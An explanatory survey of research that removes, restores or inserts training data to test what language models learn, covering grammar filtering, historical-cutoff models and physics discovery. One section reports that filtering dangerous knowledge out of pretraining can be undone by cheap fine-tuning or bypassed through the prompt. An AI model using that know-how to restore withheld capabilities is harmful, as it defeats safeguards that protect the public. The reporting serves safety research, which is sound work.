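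The results behind that average vary widely. On the rule about "ever" after "only", which Renduchintala and Bhatia later taught to GPT-2 Small with targeted text, filtering lowered the transformers' accuracy by 29.3 points. On other tests, accuracy understates the damage because it records only which sentence of a pair the model prefers, so a strong preference can become a weak one without changing the score. Jumelet and his colleagues measured the size of the preference and found that filtering generally reduced it. The tests on which accuracy held up were often those where the model trained on the full text had a strong preference to begin with.

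A later study applied the method to the poverty of the stimulus, the old argument in linguistics that children hear too few examples of certain rules to learn them from experience, so they must be born with some knowledge of grammar. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, roughly what a child hears by the age of five. They removed the direct evidence for four such rules. The comparison corpora had the same number of sentences but included this evidence at its natural rate, below 0.3% of sentences. With 50 million words, transformers averaged 69.0% accuracy without the direct evidence and 66.9% with it, where guessing would give 50%.

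Yang and colleagues report no consistent effect of direct evidence, but the results for individual rules weaken this finding. One rule determines which verb moves to the front in questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" The transformers scored 53.8% on this rule without direct evidence and 54.1% with it. They had hardly learned the rule in either condition, so the comparison can't show whether learning it depends on direct evidence. The rule for words such as "herself" is more informative because the transformers scored higher on it, with 65.1% without direct evidence and 62.1% with it.

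Results for "wanna" indicate how much scores can change for reasons other than the removal of direct evidence. English speakers accept "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" The corpora contained no direct evidence for this rule even before filtering. Yet the models trained on filtered text scored 9 to 13 points higher than the others at every corpus size. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting other questions made "wanna" relatively more common. Some of the gap may also be noise, since each condition had three runs and scores varied widely between runs.

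### Indirect evidence or leftovers?

If models infer grammar from related sentences, they should also be able to do it when researchers supply those sentences. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by adding sentences with invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia. A typical test checked whether the model preferred "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself", where "wug" stands for an invented word. They trained some models on the test sentence itself, others on a sentence with the same structure but different words ("wug is painting herself"), and others on a sentence that gave the same information in a different structure ("wug judges her work"). Each sentence appeared up to 100 times.

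The models learned from the test sentences. But for some of the seven grammatical patterns, they failed to learn even from other sentences with the same structure, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped. This seems to contradict the filtering studies. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) infer that the models in those studies may have stayed above chance because the filters left useful fragments of direct evidence in the training data.

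The results may also be compatible because the studies tested different abilities. In the filtering studies, the words in the test sentences were familiar, and models only had to apply a rule to them in a new setting. Oba and colleagues tested whether models could learn the gender, number or grammatical role of a new word from at most 100 sentences. A model could fail this test and still be able to apply the rule to familiar words. Success with direct evidence is also easy to achieve, since a model that has memorized a sentence will prefer it to an altered copy.

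Sindlinger and colleagues also removed evidence from much larger corpora, up to 5.6 billion tokens. With the two largest, filtering pushed accuracy down to chance or below for three of the four patterns they studied. The clearest case was that of words such as "ever" and "anymore", which need a suitable context, usually a negative one ("I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore"):

| Training tokens | Full corpus | Filtered corpus |
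|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34% | 18% |
| 130 million | 41% | 26% |
| 1.3 billion | 73% | 46% |
| 5.6 billion | 86% | 54% |

The gap doubled as the corpus grew. But the filtered models also improved, from a strong preference for the wrong sentence to no clear preference (54% on 100 sentence pairs is indistinguishable from guessing). Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model per condition and compared the filtered models with models trained on the full corpus. A stricter comparison would have used models trained on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random.

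These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, because the two groups defined direct evidence differently. Jumelet and his colleagues removed "ever" after "only" in one corpus, "ever" with a negation in another and "ever" in questions in a third, each time leaving the other contexts as indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues treated all suitable contexts as a single pattern and removed them together. A model can hardly learn where "anymore" belongs if its training data never uses the word properly. A claim that an ability survived filtering therefore means little without knowing how broad the filter was.

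### Influence functions as a check

Researchers can also ask which of the remaining sentences a model learned from. The exact way to measure one sentence's contribution would be to train a second model without it, which is impractical for millions of sentences. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. For a training sentence z and a test sentence t, the estimate is

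influence = g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is the gradient, which lists how much the model's error on the sentence would change if each parameter increased slightly. If z and t have similar gradients, a training step that reduces the error on z also reduces it on t. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the error is flat, since parameters move further there. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

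Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used this method on the same Wikipedia corpus and with the same 15 filters as Jumelet and colleagues. For each pattern, they ranked all 2.4 million training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for grammatical sentences. They set aside the sentences the filter identified as direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Then they trained some new models without those 60,000 sentences and others without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

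Removing the influential sentences did more harm for all 15 patterns, with each of five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. The researchers chose the sentences using one set of test pairs and measured the loss on another, so the result isn't circular. The sentences were also specific to their pattern, since removing those chosen for one pattern caused a median loss of only 0.3 points on the others.

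Many of the influential sentences look like indirect evidence. One test requires "themselves" rather than "itself" in a long sentence about patients, with a clause between the subject and the verb. An influential sentence for this test, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the right pronoun and a plural subject but no intervening clause. The influential sentences typically met 4.7 times as many of the filter's structural conditions as random ones did.

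This is good evidence that related sentences contribute to grammatical learning, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Dai and colleagues left the direct evidence in the corpus when they removed the indirect evidence, so they didn't test what a model can learn from indirect evidence alone. They also didn't check by hand how many of the 60,000 sentences were direct evidence that the filters had missed. They expect few, because the original researchers deliberately made the filters broad. Still, a sentence that meets most of a filter's conditions could be a close relative of the pattern or an example of it that the parsing software misread. The largest losses tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned, where a small change in the data can easily change a model's preference.

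Influence functions also need checking, so Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the method could find sentences they already knew were relevant. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, at most 30% of the ten sentences ranked highest for tests of "himself" and "herself" contained the pattern, compared with 100% for a standard keyword search. The method did better on these tests in models trained on less text. For a pattern involving "there are", its best result was 86%. Many of the sentences without the pattern were still related to the test, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a test about "the boy hurt himself". The method is therefore useful for finding candidates, which researchers then have to confirm by retraining, as Dai and colleagues did.

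These studies make it very likely that models learn some grammar from indirect evidence. The evidence is strongest for "a beautiful five days", because Misra and Mahowald identified the related phrases and showed that removing them mattered. It is weaker for the general claim. Testing that claim would require removing the direct evidence and the most influential indirect evidence together, after reading a good sample of both.

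### Removing a field of knowledge

AI developers have a practical reason to remove much more than a single grammatical rule, since a model that never learned a dangerous subject can't easily help anyone misuse it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such a subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping everything else, including biology, the most closely related subject.

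Most earlier work filtered whole documents. If an article about something else contains one medical paragraph, removing the article also discards harmless text, while keeping it leaves the medical paragraph in the training data. Even short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scraps quoted in English pages.

They therefore trained a classifier to judge each token in context, so that it could tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. They used its judgments in two ways. In loss masking, the model still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaced the tokens, so the model never read them. For the same drop in medical performance, filtering tokens reduced biology performance less than filtering documents did.

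Their headline result is a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 for token removal at the largest scale, against about 30 for document filtering. To calculate it, they first measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text. They then took a series of unfiltered models of increasing size, plotted their error on medical text against the computation used to train them, and read off how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. The slowdown is the ratio:

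slowdown = computation used for the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model would need to match it on medical text

A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. It doesn't mean that teaching the filtered model medicine would take 7,000 times as long. The exact number deserves some caution, because the paper describes its models as spanning a factor of about 100 in computation, so a ratio of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the line well below the smallest model. But 7,000 is so much larger than 30 that the ranking of the two methods is hardly in doubt.

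The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They answered open questions with statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". With token filtering, their scores dropped slightly in biology and stayed the same in other subjects. A general shortage of training text would have lowered scores in the other subjects too, so checking them serves much the same purpose as a comparison with a model trained on text from which material was removed at random.

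The classifier had an error rate of about 11% on its own reference labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removed more text, though this also somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

### Whether the removal lasts

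Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, and an experiment with protein models suggests why. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed one sensitive class of proteins from the training data of models that learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On one prediction task, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did for the removed class, but 99% as much for other proteins. The filtered models still improved on the removed class as they grew, but the unfiltered models improved faster, so the gap between them widened.

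The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the removed data. At every size, the models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts within about 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of their pretraining data. The computing cost rose with model size but was less than $80 even for the largest model.

Language models seem to behave similarly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, describes a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained with the same kind of filtering, applied to whole documents. Rathi and Radford write that this model was ten times more resistant to retraining than models with the best safeguards added after training. Maiwald and colleagues report that undoing the filtering took up to 305 million tokens, which they estimate would now cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Rathi and Radford also found filtering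 more durable than unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose an ability. At their largest scale, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to regain its medical performance as the unlearned model did.

Filtering is therefore one of the better safeguards available to a developer who publishes a model's parameters, though it is still easy to defeat. The quick recovery is also useful evidence about what models can learn. It indicates that the filtered models failed because of their training data, and that whatever else they needed for the ability was already in place or easy to add.

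Some of the recovery didn't require the missing data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on labeled examples from outside the removed class, it closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one task. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so a clear difference remained.

### Rebuilding a missing fact from hints

A filter for a fact usually targets sentences that state it, but the rest of the corpus may still imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a language model can infer a fact from hints scattered across many training documents. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city that no document identified. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without having any of the documents in its prompt or writing out intermediate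 steps. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on inputs and outputs of an unknown function could write down its definition.

These results show that deleting explicit statements may not be enough. They are less worrying for the removal of a whole field, because the models had already learned a great deal about Paris, coins and functions in pretraining and only had to connect a new label to something familiar. Rathi and Radford's models were trained on plenty of biology but didn't infer medicine from it, although they had only 1.8 billion parameters and a larger model might infer more.

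Sindlinger and colleagues removed facts from pretraining itself, which is closer to the situation a developer would face. For each fact, such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they deleted every sentence that mentioned both names. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it alone. The model trained on all of Wikipedia knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts they tested. The filtered model missed only 261 of these, so it still knew about 400 without the sentences that should have taught them.

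Not all 400 can be credited to reasoning from hints. The filter could miss a sentence that used an unusual name for a place, and a person's name can be enough to guess a country of birth. Filtering also changed the test itself, because models had to pick each answer from a fixed list of candidates. With most mentions of Warsaw removed, for example, the filtered model correctly named Prague as the Czech capital, while the full model had chosen Warsaw. The filtered model got roughly 160 facts right that the full model had got wrong, which suggests that much of the score depends on which wrong answers are available. A cleaner test would use invented facts and control both the hints and the statements.

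A model may not need to rebuild the missing knowledge if someone puts it in the prompt. Rathi and Radford report that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the withheld information when it was in the prompt, and they recommend combining filtering with safeguards added after training.

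## Training on old text or raw observations to test for discovery

Researchers can train a model on text written before a cutoff date and test whether it arrives at a later idea by itself. A corpus that ends in 1911 should contain nothing that people found out later, including things nobody would have thought to filter. Researchers also don't have to define what they are removing, as they would to filter out medicine or a grammatical rule.

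Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that he suggested training a language model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

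The cutoff date of the training data determines how much is left to discover. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, which became a foundation of general relativity. A model with a 1911 cutoff could build on both ideas, which a model with a 1900 cutoff would have to discover itself.

Researchers train historical models from scratch because telling an existing model to ignore everything after 1911, though much cheaper, doesn't work well. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of economic forecasting, cites a finding that such an instruction leaves a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance.

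### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin model on modern web text.

Their most unusual test was programming in Python, which did not exist in 1930. They used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and put a few randomly chosen Python functions into each prompt as examples. They measured the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Across model pairs of increasing size, the models trained on old text did far worse than their modern twins, though they slowly improved with scale. All their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to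 a program in the prompt.

The most interesting solution involved a cipher. The prompt included a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that reverses it. Talkie copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that mostly copies and occasionally changes a symbol would also find this solution in some of its 100 attempts. It would help to know how often talkie made this change and how often it made useless ones.

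On standard tests, talkie did about as well as its twin in language understanding and numeracy but worse in general knowledge. Some of the knowledge questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain the remaining difference on some tests. Because the twins' training texts differ in more than date, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing decades.

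The wording of a test can also put an old-text model at a disadvantage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested this with TypewriterLM, a later release with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They took a common-sense test where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, removed questions that required modern knowledge, and had Claude rewrite many of the others in 1800s prose. Baking cookies, for example, became baking biscuits at the hearth. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with 1.55 billion parameters, led TypewriterLM by 12 points before the rewriting (48.2% against 36.2%) and by about 1 point afterwards (41.2% against 40.0%).

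TypewriterLM is smaller than talkie. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 (OpenAI's leading model of 2020) in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September their page still listed only the 13-billion-parameter model.

### How later knowledge gets in

A test can't show that a model discovered something if the answer was in its training data, and old documents often contain newer text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with an updated preface in its 1960 edition. Library catalogues also contain wrong dates, and editors add footnotes long after an author's death.

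Levine and colleagues tried to remove such documents with a classifier that looked for anachronistic words and phrases, but it missed some. When they asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. (Their report attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another.) The larger model can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder reports that when someone asked it directly whether a second world war was coming, it answered that the madness of 1914–1918 had passed. Leaked knowledge can therefore appear in one answer and not in another, so a few answers without it don't prove that a model has none.

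Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks to a likely source, the catalogue dates of journals and other serials. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A serial's catalogue date can be the year the series began, so a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* that mentions the 1964 act could pass the filter with a date of 1789.

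Knowledge from after the cutoff can enter a model before training begins, through the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer usually gives common words their own token and splits rare words into pieces. *SciTBERT* (2026) warns that a tokenizer built on a full modern corpus favors terms that only became common after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building their tokenizer from the historical text.

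To estimate how much had leaked, they asked each model about up to 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Under their strict criterion, a model had to give the right year and at least one correct fact that wasn't in the question. Under the relaxed criterion, a correct fact was enough. The chat version of talkie met the strict criterion for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and 0.0% of the later ones. Under the relaxed criterion, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

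These low leakage rates may understate the problem, because a model with poor recall of its own period will also fail to reveal much of what has leaked. The best version of TypewriterLM met the strict criterion for only 6.2% of the events before 1914. Larger models will probably remember more of the few modern documents in their training data, and Luo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse.

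Even a leakage rate below 1%, which is negligible for most uses, matters a great deal for the relativity test because one misdated physics textbook could explain a success. Leakage casts less doubt on a failure, since leaked knowledge would only have made the task easier.

### Modern teachers

Later information can also leak in through post-training. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) shows formally that leakage disappears if the pretraining text and the text used for instruction tuning (fine-tuning on questions and answers) are both independent of the text used in the test. In practice, both have to predate the cutoff. This is hard to arrange because developers now usually use a strong modern model to write or grade the tuning examples.

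Levine and colleagues first turned old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias into pairs of requests and answers. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's responses, and trained talkie to produce the kind that Claude preferred. Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behavior less authentic, and report that the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles after the process.

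It is hard to change a model's style without also leaking facts to it. A judge with knowledge of modern physics may give higher scores to answers that happen to point toward it, and thousands of such scores could steer the model toward ideas that appear nowhere in its corpus. This is a particular danger when the test is whether the model can discover such ideas itself.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a training answer only if all its words, apart from a short list such as "the" and "this", came from one historical passage. Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and human reviewers checked those questions for knowledge from after the historical period. Their models followed instructions about as well as another historical model trained on unrestricted answers from a modern model, so the restriction did little harm.

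### Bad scans

Because all text from before 1931 started on paper, researchers depend on optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of pages into text. OCR often fails on old print. For example, part of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in talkie's training data is an almost unreadable string of carets and broken words.

Levine and colleagues trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same books to measure how much machine transcription harms learning. With the same amount of computation, the machine-transcribed text gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of the human-transcribed text, averaged over 63 tests. Simple cleaning rules raised this to about 70%. Some apparent limits of historical knowledge are therefore caused by poor transcription of the scans.

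Newer OCR systems built on vision-language models are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts into the text, which can make leakage worse. The team is developing its own OCR system for historical text to avoid this.

### Quantum theory from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text written before 1900 to test whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets.

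The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. It didn't develop the idea further, and it failed in most cases. Its answers usually imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the observations.

Even the good answer may come more from memory than from reasoning. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes described X-rays as pulses of this kind, and Newton had described light as particles two centuries earlier. A model trained on text from before 1900 could have learned either idea. Before crediting the model with a discovery, one would want to know how often it gave this answer, how often it gave wrong answers with equal confidence, and whether it could derive a consequence that wasn't in the prompt, such as how the energy of the electrons depends on the color of the light.

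The prompts also contained part of the solution. Hla provided the elevator thought experiment that had led Einstein toward general relativity. In 1900, nobody knew which of many unexplained observations would matter. Someone who uses today's knowledge to select the right ones has already solved part of the problem, even if the training data is clean.

### Orbits without gravity

Historical text mixes observations with the theories of its time. Researchers can avoid this by training on observations alone, and if they simulate the observations, they also know the law that generated them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws, recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that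 weren't in its training data.

Astronomers could do this before Newton. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and predicted them very well without knowing what caused them. Newton later explained them with a law that also applies to falling objects and tides:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had learned Newton's law of gravitation or only the patterns of planetary motion that Kepler described.

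They fine-tuned it on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. A model that already used something like Newton's law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to predict forces elsewhere, but this model's predictions were poor. They then used symbolic regression, a method that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by those predictions. They got a different and physically meaningless formula for each subset of the data.

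In a more general test that doesn't depend on forces, they repeatedly fine-tuned the model on small invented datasets whose answers depended only on the true state of the system, such as the planets' relative positions and velocities. They then checked whether the model extended these answers as an ideal learner with access to the true state would, and it did so only weakly. Models trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, although two boards with the same legal moves can have different pieces on them. Predicting a legal move requires only the list of legal moves, so training on that task does little to make a model keep track of the rest of the board.

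In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with the planets to details of the setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The model started training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from the data. It learned this only roughly, and the best linear prediction of a bin's position from its internal representation had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Without accurate positions, a model can't compute the distance r, which it needs to compute the force.

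Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models plain numbers instead of tokens. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, and predictions became better than with tokens. But a model that saw 100 past positions still behaved like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the orbit. The shape of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the model's internal state (R² of about 0.998), and the force could be read less accurately (about 0.9).

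They then let the model see only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the model had to work out the acceleration. The force was now readable with an R² of about 0.999.

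This refutes the idea that transformers can't represent the force when they learn from orbits, but it doesn't quite show a machine discovering gravity. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs two. The equation also shows that a network that predicts accurately from two positions is nearly guaranteed to contain the force somewhere. They used the same strength of gravity in every simulated system and didn't repeat the fine-tuning on forces, so they haven't shown that their model would apply one law to systems with different masses.

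The longer context gave better predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Rewarding the model only for accuracy therefore favored Kepler's ellipses. Finding the deeper law required some other pressure, which came from the researchers.

### Zahavy's argument and the unit distance problem

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in distinguishing three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as in a mathematical proof. Induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction invents a hypothesis to explain a surprising observation. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of the abduction that science requires.

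Zahavy's main example is general relativity. Newton's theory was already extremely accurate before Einstein. Physicists knew of one clear discrepancy, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, and many blamed it on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, so it would have had no reason to develop a new theory. Einstein instead imagined what a person would feel while falling from a roof or standing in an accelerating elevator, and concluded that acceleration and gravity were the same thing. Zahavy believes that AI would need a realistic simulation of the physical world, in which it could act, to make such a leap. He accepts that a language model given Einstein's starting assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

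The point about missing errors is convincing for a system that fits curves to astronomical data, but less so for a trained language model, which can generate a hypothesis without an error signal from planetary data. Zahavy also concedes that such a model could plausibly detect that a constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time. An inconsistency between two theories is a reason to look for a new one even when the measurements fit, and Zahavy describes a conflict of this sort as Einstein's motive.

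His paper is an argument from history and doesn't include an experiment. Relevant evidence came from mathematics four months later, in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle since Paul Erdős proposed it in 1946. Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. AI resolved other famous open problems later that year.

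An open problem has one advantage over a historical cutoff as a test of discovery. Researchers don't have to remove the answer from the training data, because nobody has written it down yet, so they can use the strongest available model and its full training corpus. However, they can't tell which parts of that corpus made the result possible.

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, calls the disproof a genuine conceptual advance. Zhang Jiaxin reports that, in Mullainathan's view, the model introduced new, small-scale abstractions rather than finding the disproof by brute-force search. Mullainathan adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and didn't make the kind of sudden leap between seemingly unrelated things that Einstein did.

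If he is right, the strong form of Zahavy's claim is hard to maintain. Zahavy limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences, but he calls the need for an abductive jump universal, so that claim covers mathematics too. A system that can't form new ideas shouldn't be able to introduce new abstractions, even small ones. A defender could reply that Erdős had supplied the question and that a proof is either valid or not, whereas Einstein had to decide what needed explaining. That reply is reasonable, but an inability to choose problems and first principles would be a much narrower gap than an inability to form hypotheses.

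### Why small historical models can't settle it

A clean success by a better version of talkie would be very strong evidence that models can make discoveries, but a failure at the present scale would be only weak evidence that they can't. Luo and colleagues gave several models an easy and a harder set of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, on which guessing would score about 25%.

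| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easy set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | web text, up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | modern, up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla published GPT-1900, which did no better than guessing on the harder questions, though their modern wording may have lowered its score by a few points. A model that can't answer school science questions will fail to discover quantum theory whatever its cutoff date, and we can't tell from its failure whether it lacked modern physics, general ability or a capacity for invention.

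Scale will help, but the supply of old text is finite. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than 2% of the more than 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022, but a 1911 cutoff would leave less. A model trained on English text, as talkie and TypewriterLM were, would also miss the papers that a physicist in 1911 would have started from, because Einstein published in German.

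Researchers could at least use a second model to check when the test becomes informative. They could train a model of the same size on the same old text plus modern physics textbooks, then ask it to derive the equations of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. If even this model failed, the failure of the model trained only on old text would not be evidence about whether models can make discoveries.

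## Adding measured amounts of material to a real training run

A model trained only on old books or generated problems lacks much of what ordinary models know, which makes its failures hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this by replacing a small, known amount of an ordinary training corpus with the material they want to study. The model still learns English, facts and some reasoning from the rest, so the result is a better guide to how commercial models would respond to the same material. This can also be cheaper, because researchers can use a published model trained on the unchanged corpus for comparison.

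The drawback is that researchers know how much they added but not how much the corpus already contained. They can search it for matching text, but such a search misses reworded material. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, removed 7,540 documents that matched the book passages, biographies and test questions they planned to insert.

### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, from scratch on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight high-end chips. They used the same starting parameters as the original and the same text in the same order, except where they swapped in their own material. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

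The researchers put ten experiments into the same run. They reasoned that a model learns many unrelated things at once during pretraining, so they should be able to change several of them at once. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. Of those tokens, 2.6 billion were ordinary text from an unused part of the same corpus, so the intervention was smaller than the total suggests. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments had left alone, the new model scored 55.15% and its twin scored 55.51%.

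Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave the same qualitative results. In one, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers. Accuracy rose by about 1 point with four repetitions of a question and by 19 points with 144. In another, they removed every exact copy of 1,000 passages that the original model could recite. The new model still completed 74.4% of them word for word. Many of these passages were software licences and similar boilerplate, and the corpus presumably still contained slightly different versions of them.

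Three experiments were new, and the other two have no reported results yet. Two of the new experiments, one on facts and one on reasoning, are directly relevant to how much material a model needs to learn an ability.

### Inserting a fact until the model knows it

Researchers normally decide in advance how much material to add, then measure what the model learns. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead chose how well the model should know the material and let a program adjust the amount. They used four invented texts, including one about the 40th government of Mars, and had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. They also wrote four questions about each text, so specific that a model that hadn't been trained on the texts would almost certainly fail them.

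Every 1,000 training steps, the program measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers and compared it with a rising target:

target = 0.08 × (steps completed ÷ 100,000)

Halfway through training, for example, the target was 0.04. If the measured value was more than 5% below the target, the program doubled the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps, and if it was more than 5% above, the program halved it. Doubling and halving caused spikes, so the researchers later capped each change at 256 texts, and then at 64.

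The final probability was 0.05, short of the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. Bordt and Pawelczyk call this successful acquisition, which seems to overstate the result. The program had inserted 26 million tokens in total, with each text making up about 0.003% of the training data. That amount is a rough estimate of what the model needed to reach this level, and a smaller dose with better timing might have been enough. The method also can't show how knowledge depends on dose, because the dose depended on how much the model already knew, so measuring that relationship would require testing several fixed doses.

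### A small dose of reasoning problems

For the reasoning experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training data with 500,000 generated word problems. These resembled Zhang and colleagues' zoo problems and had solutions in the same "Define … as" form, but the numbers wrapped around after 22. None needed more than 10 steps to solve. Each test prompt included three solved examples, and a random guess would be right 4.3% of the time.

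| Steps in the solution | Model with the problems | Twin without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 11 | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 2.6% |

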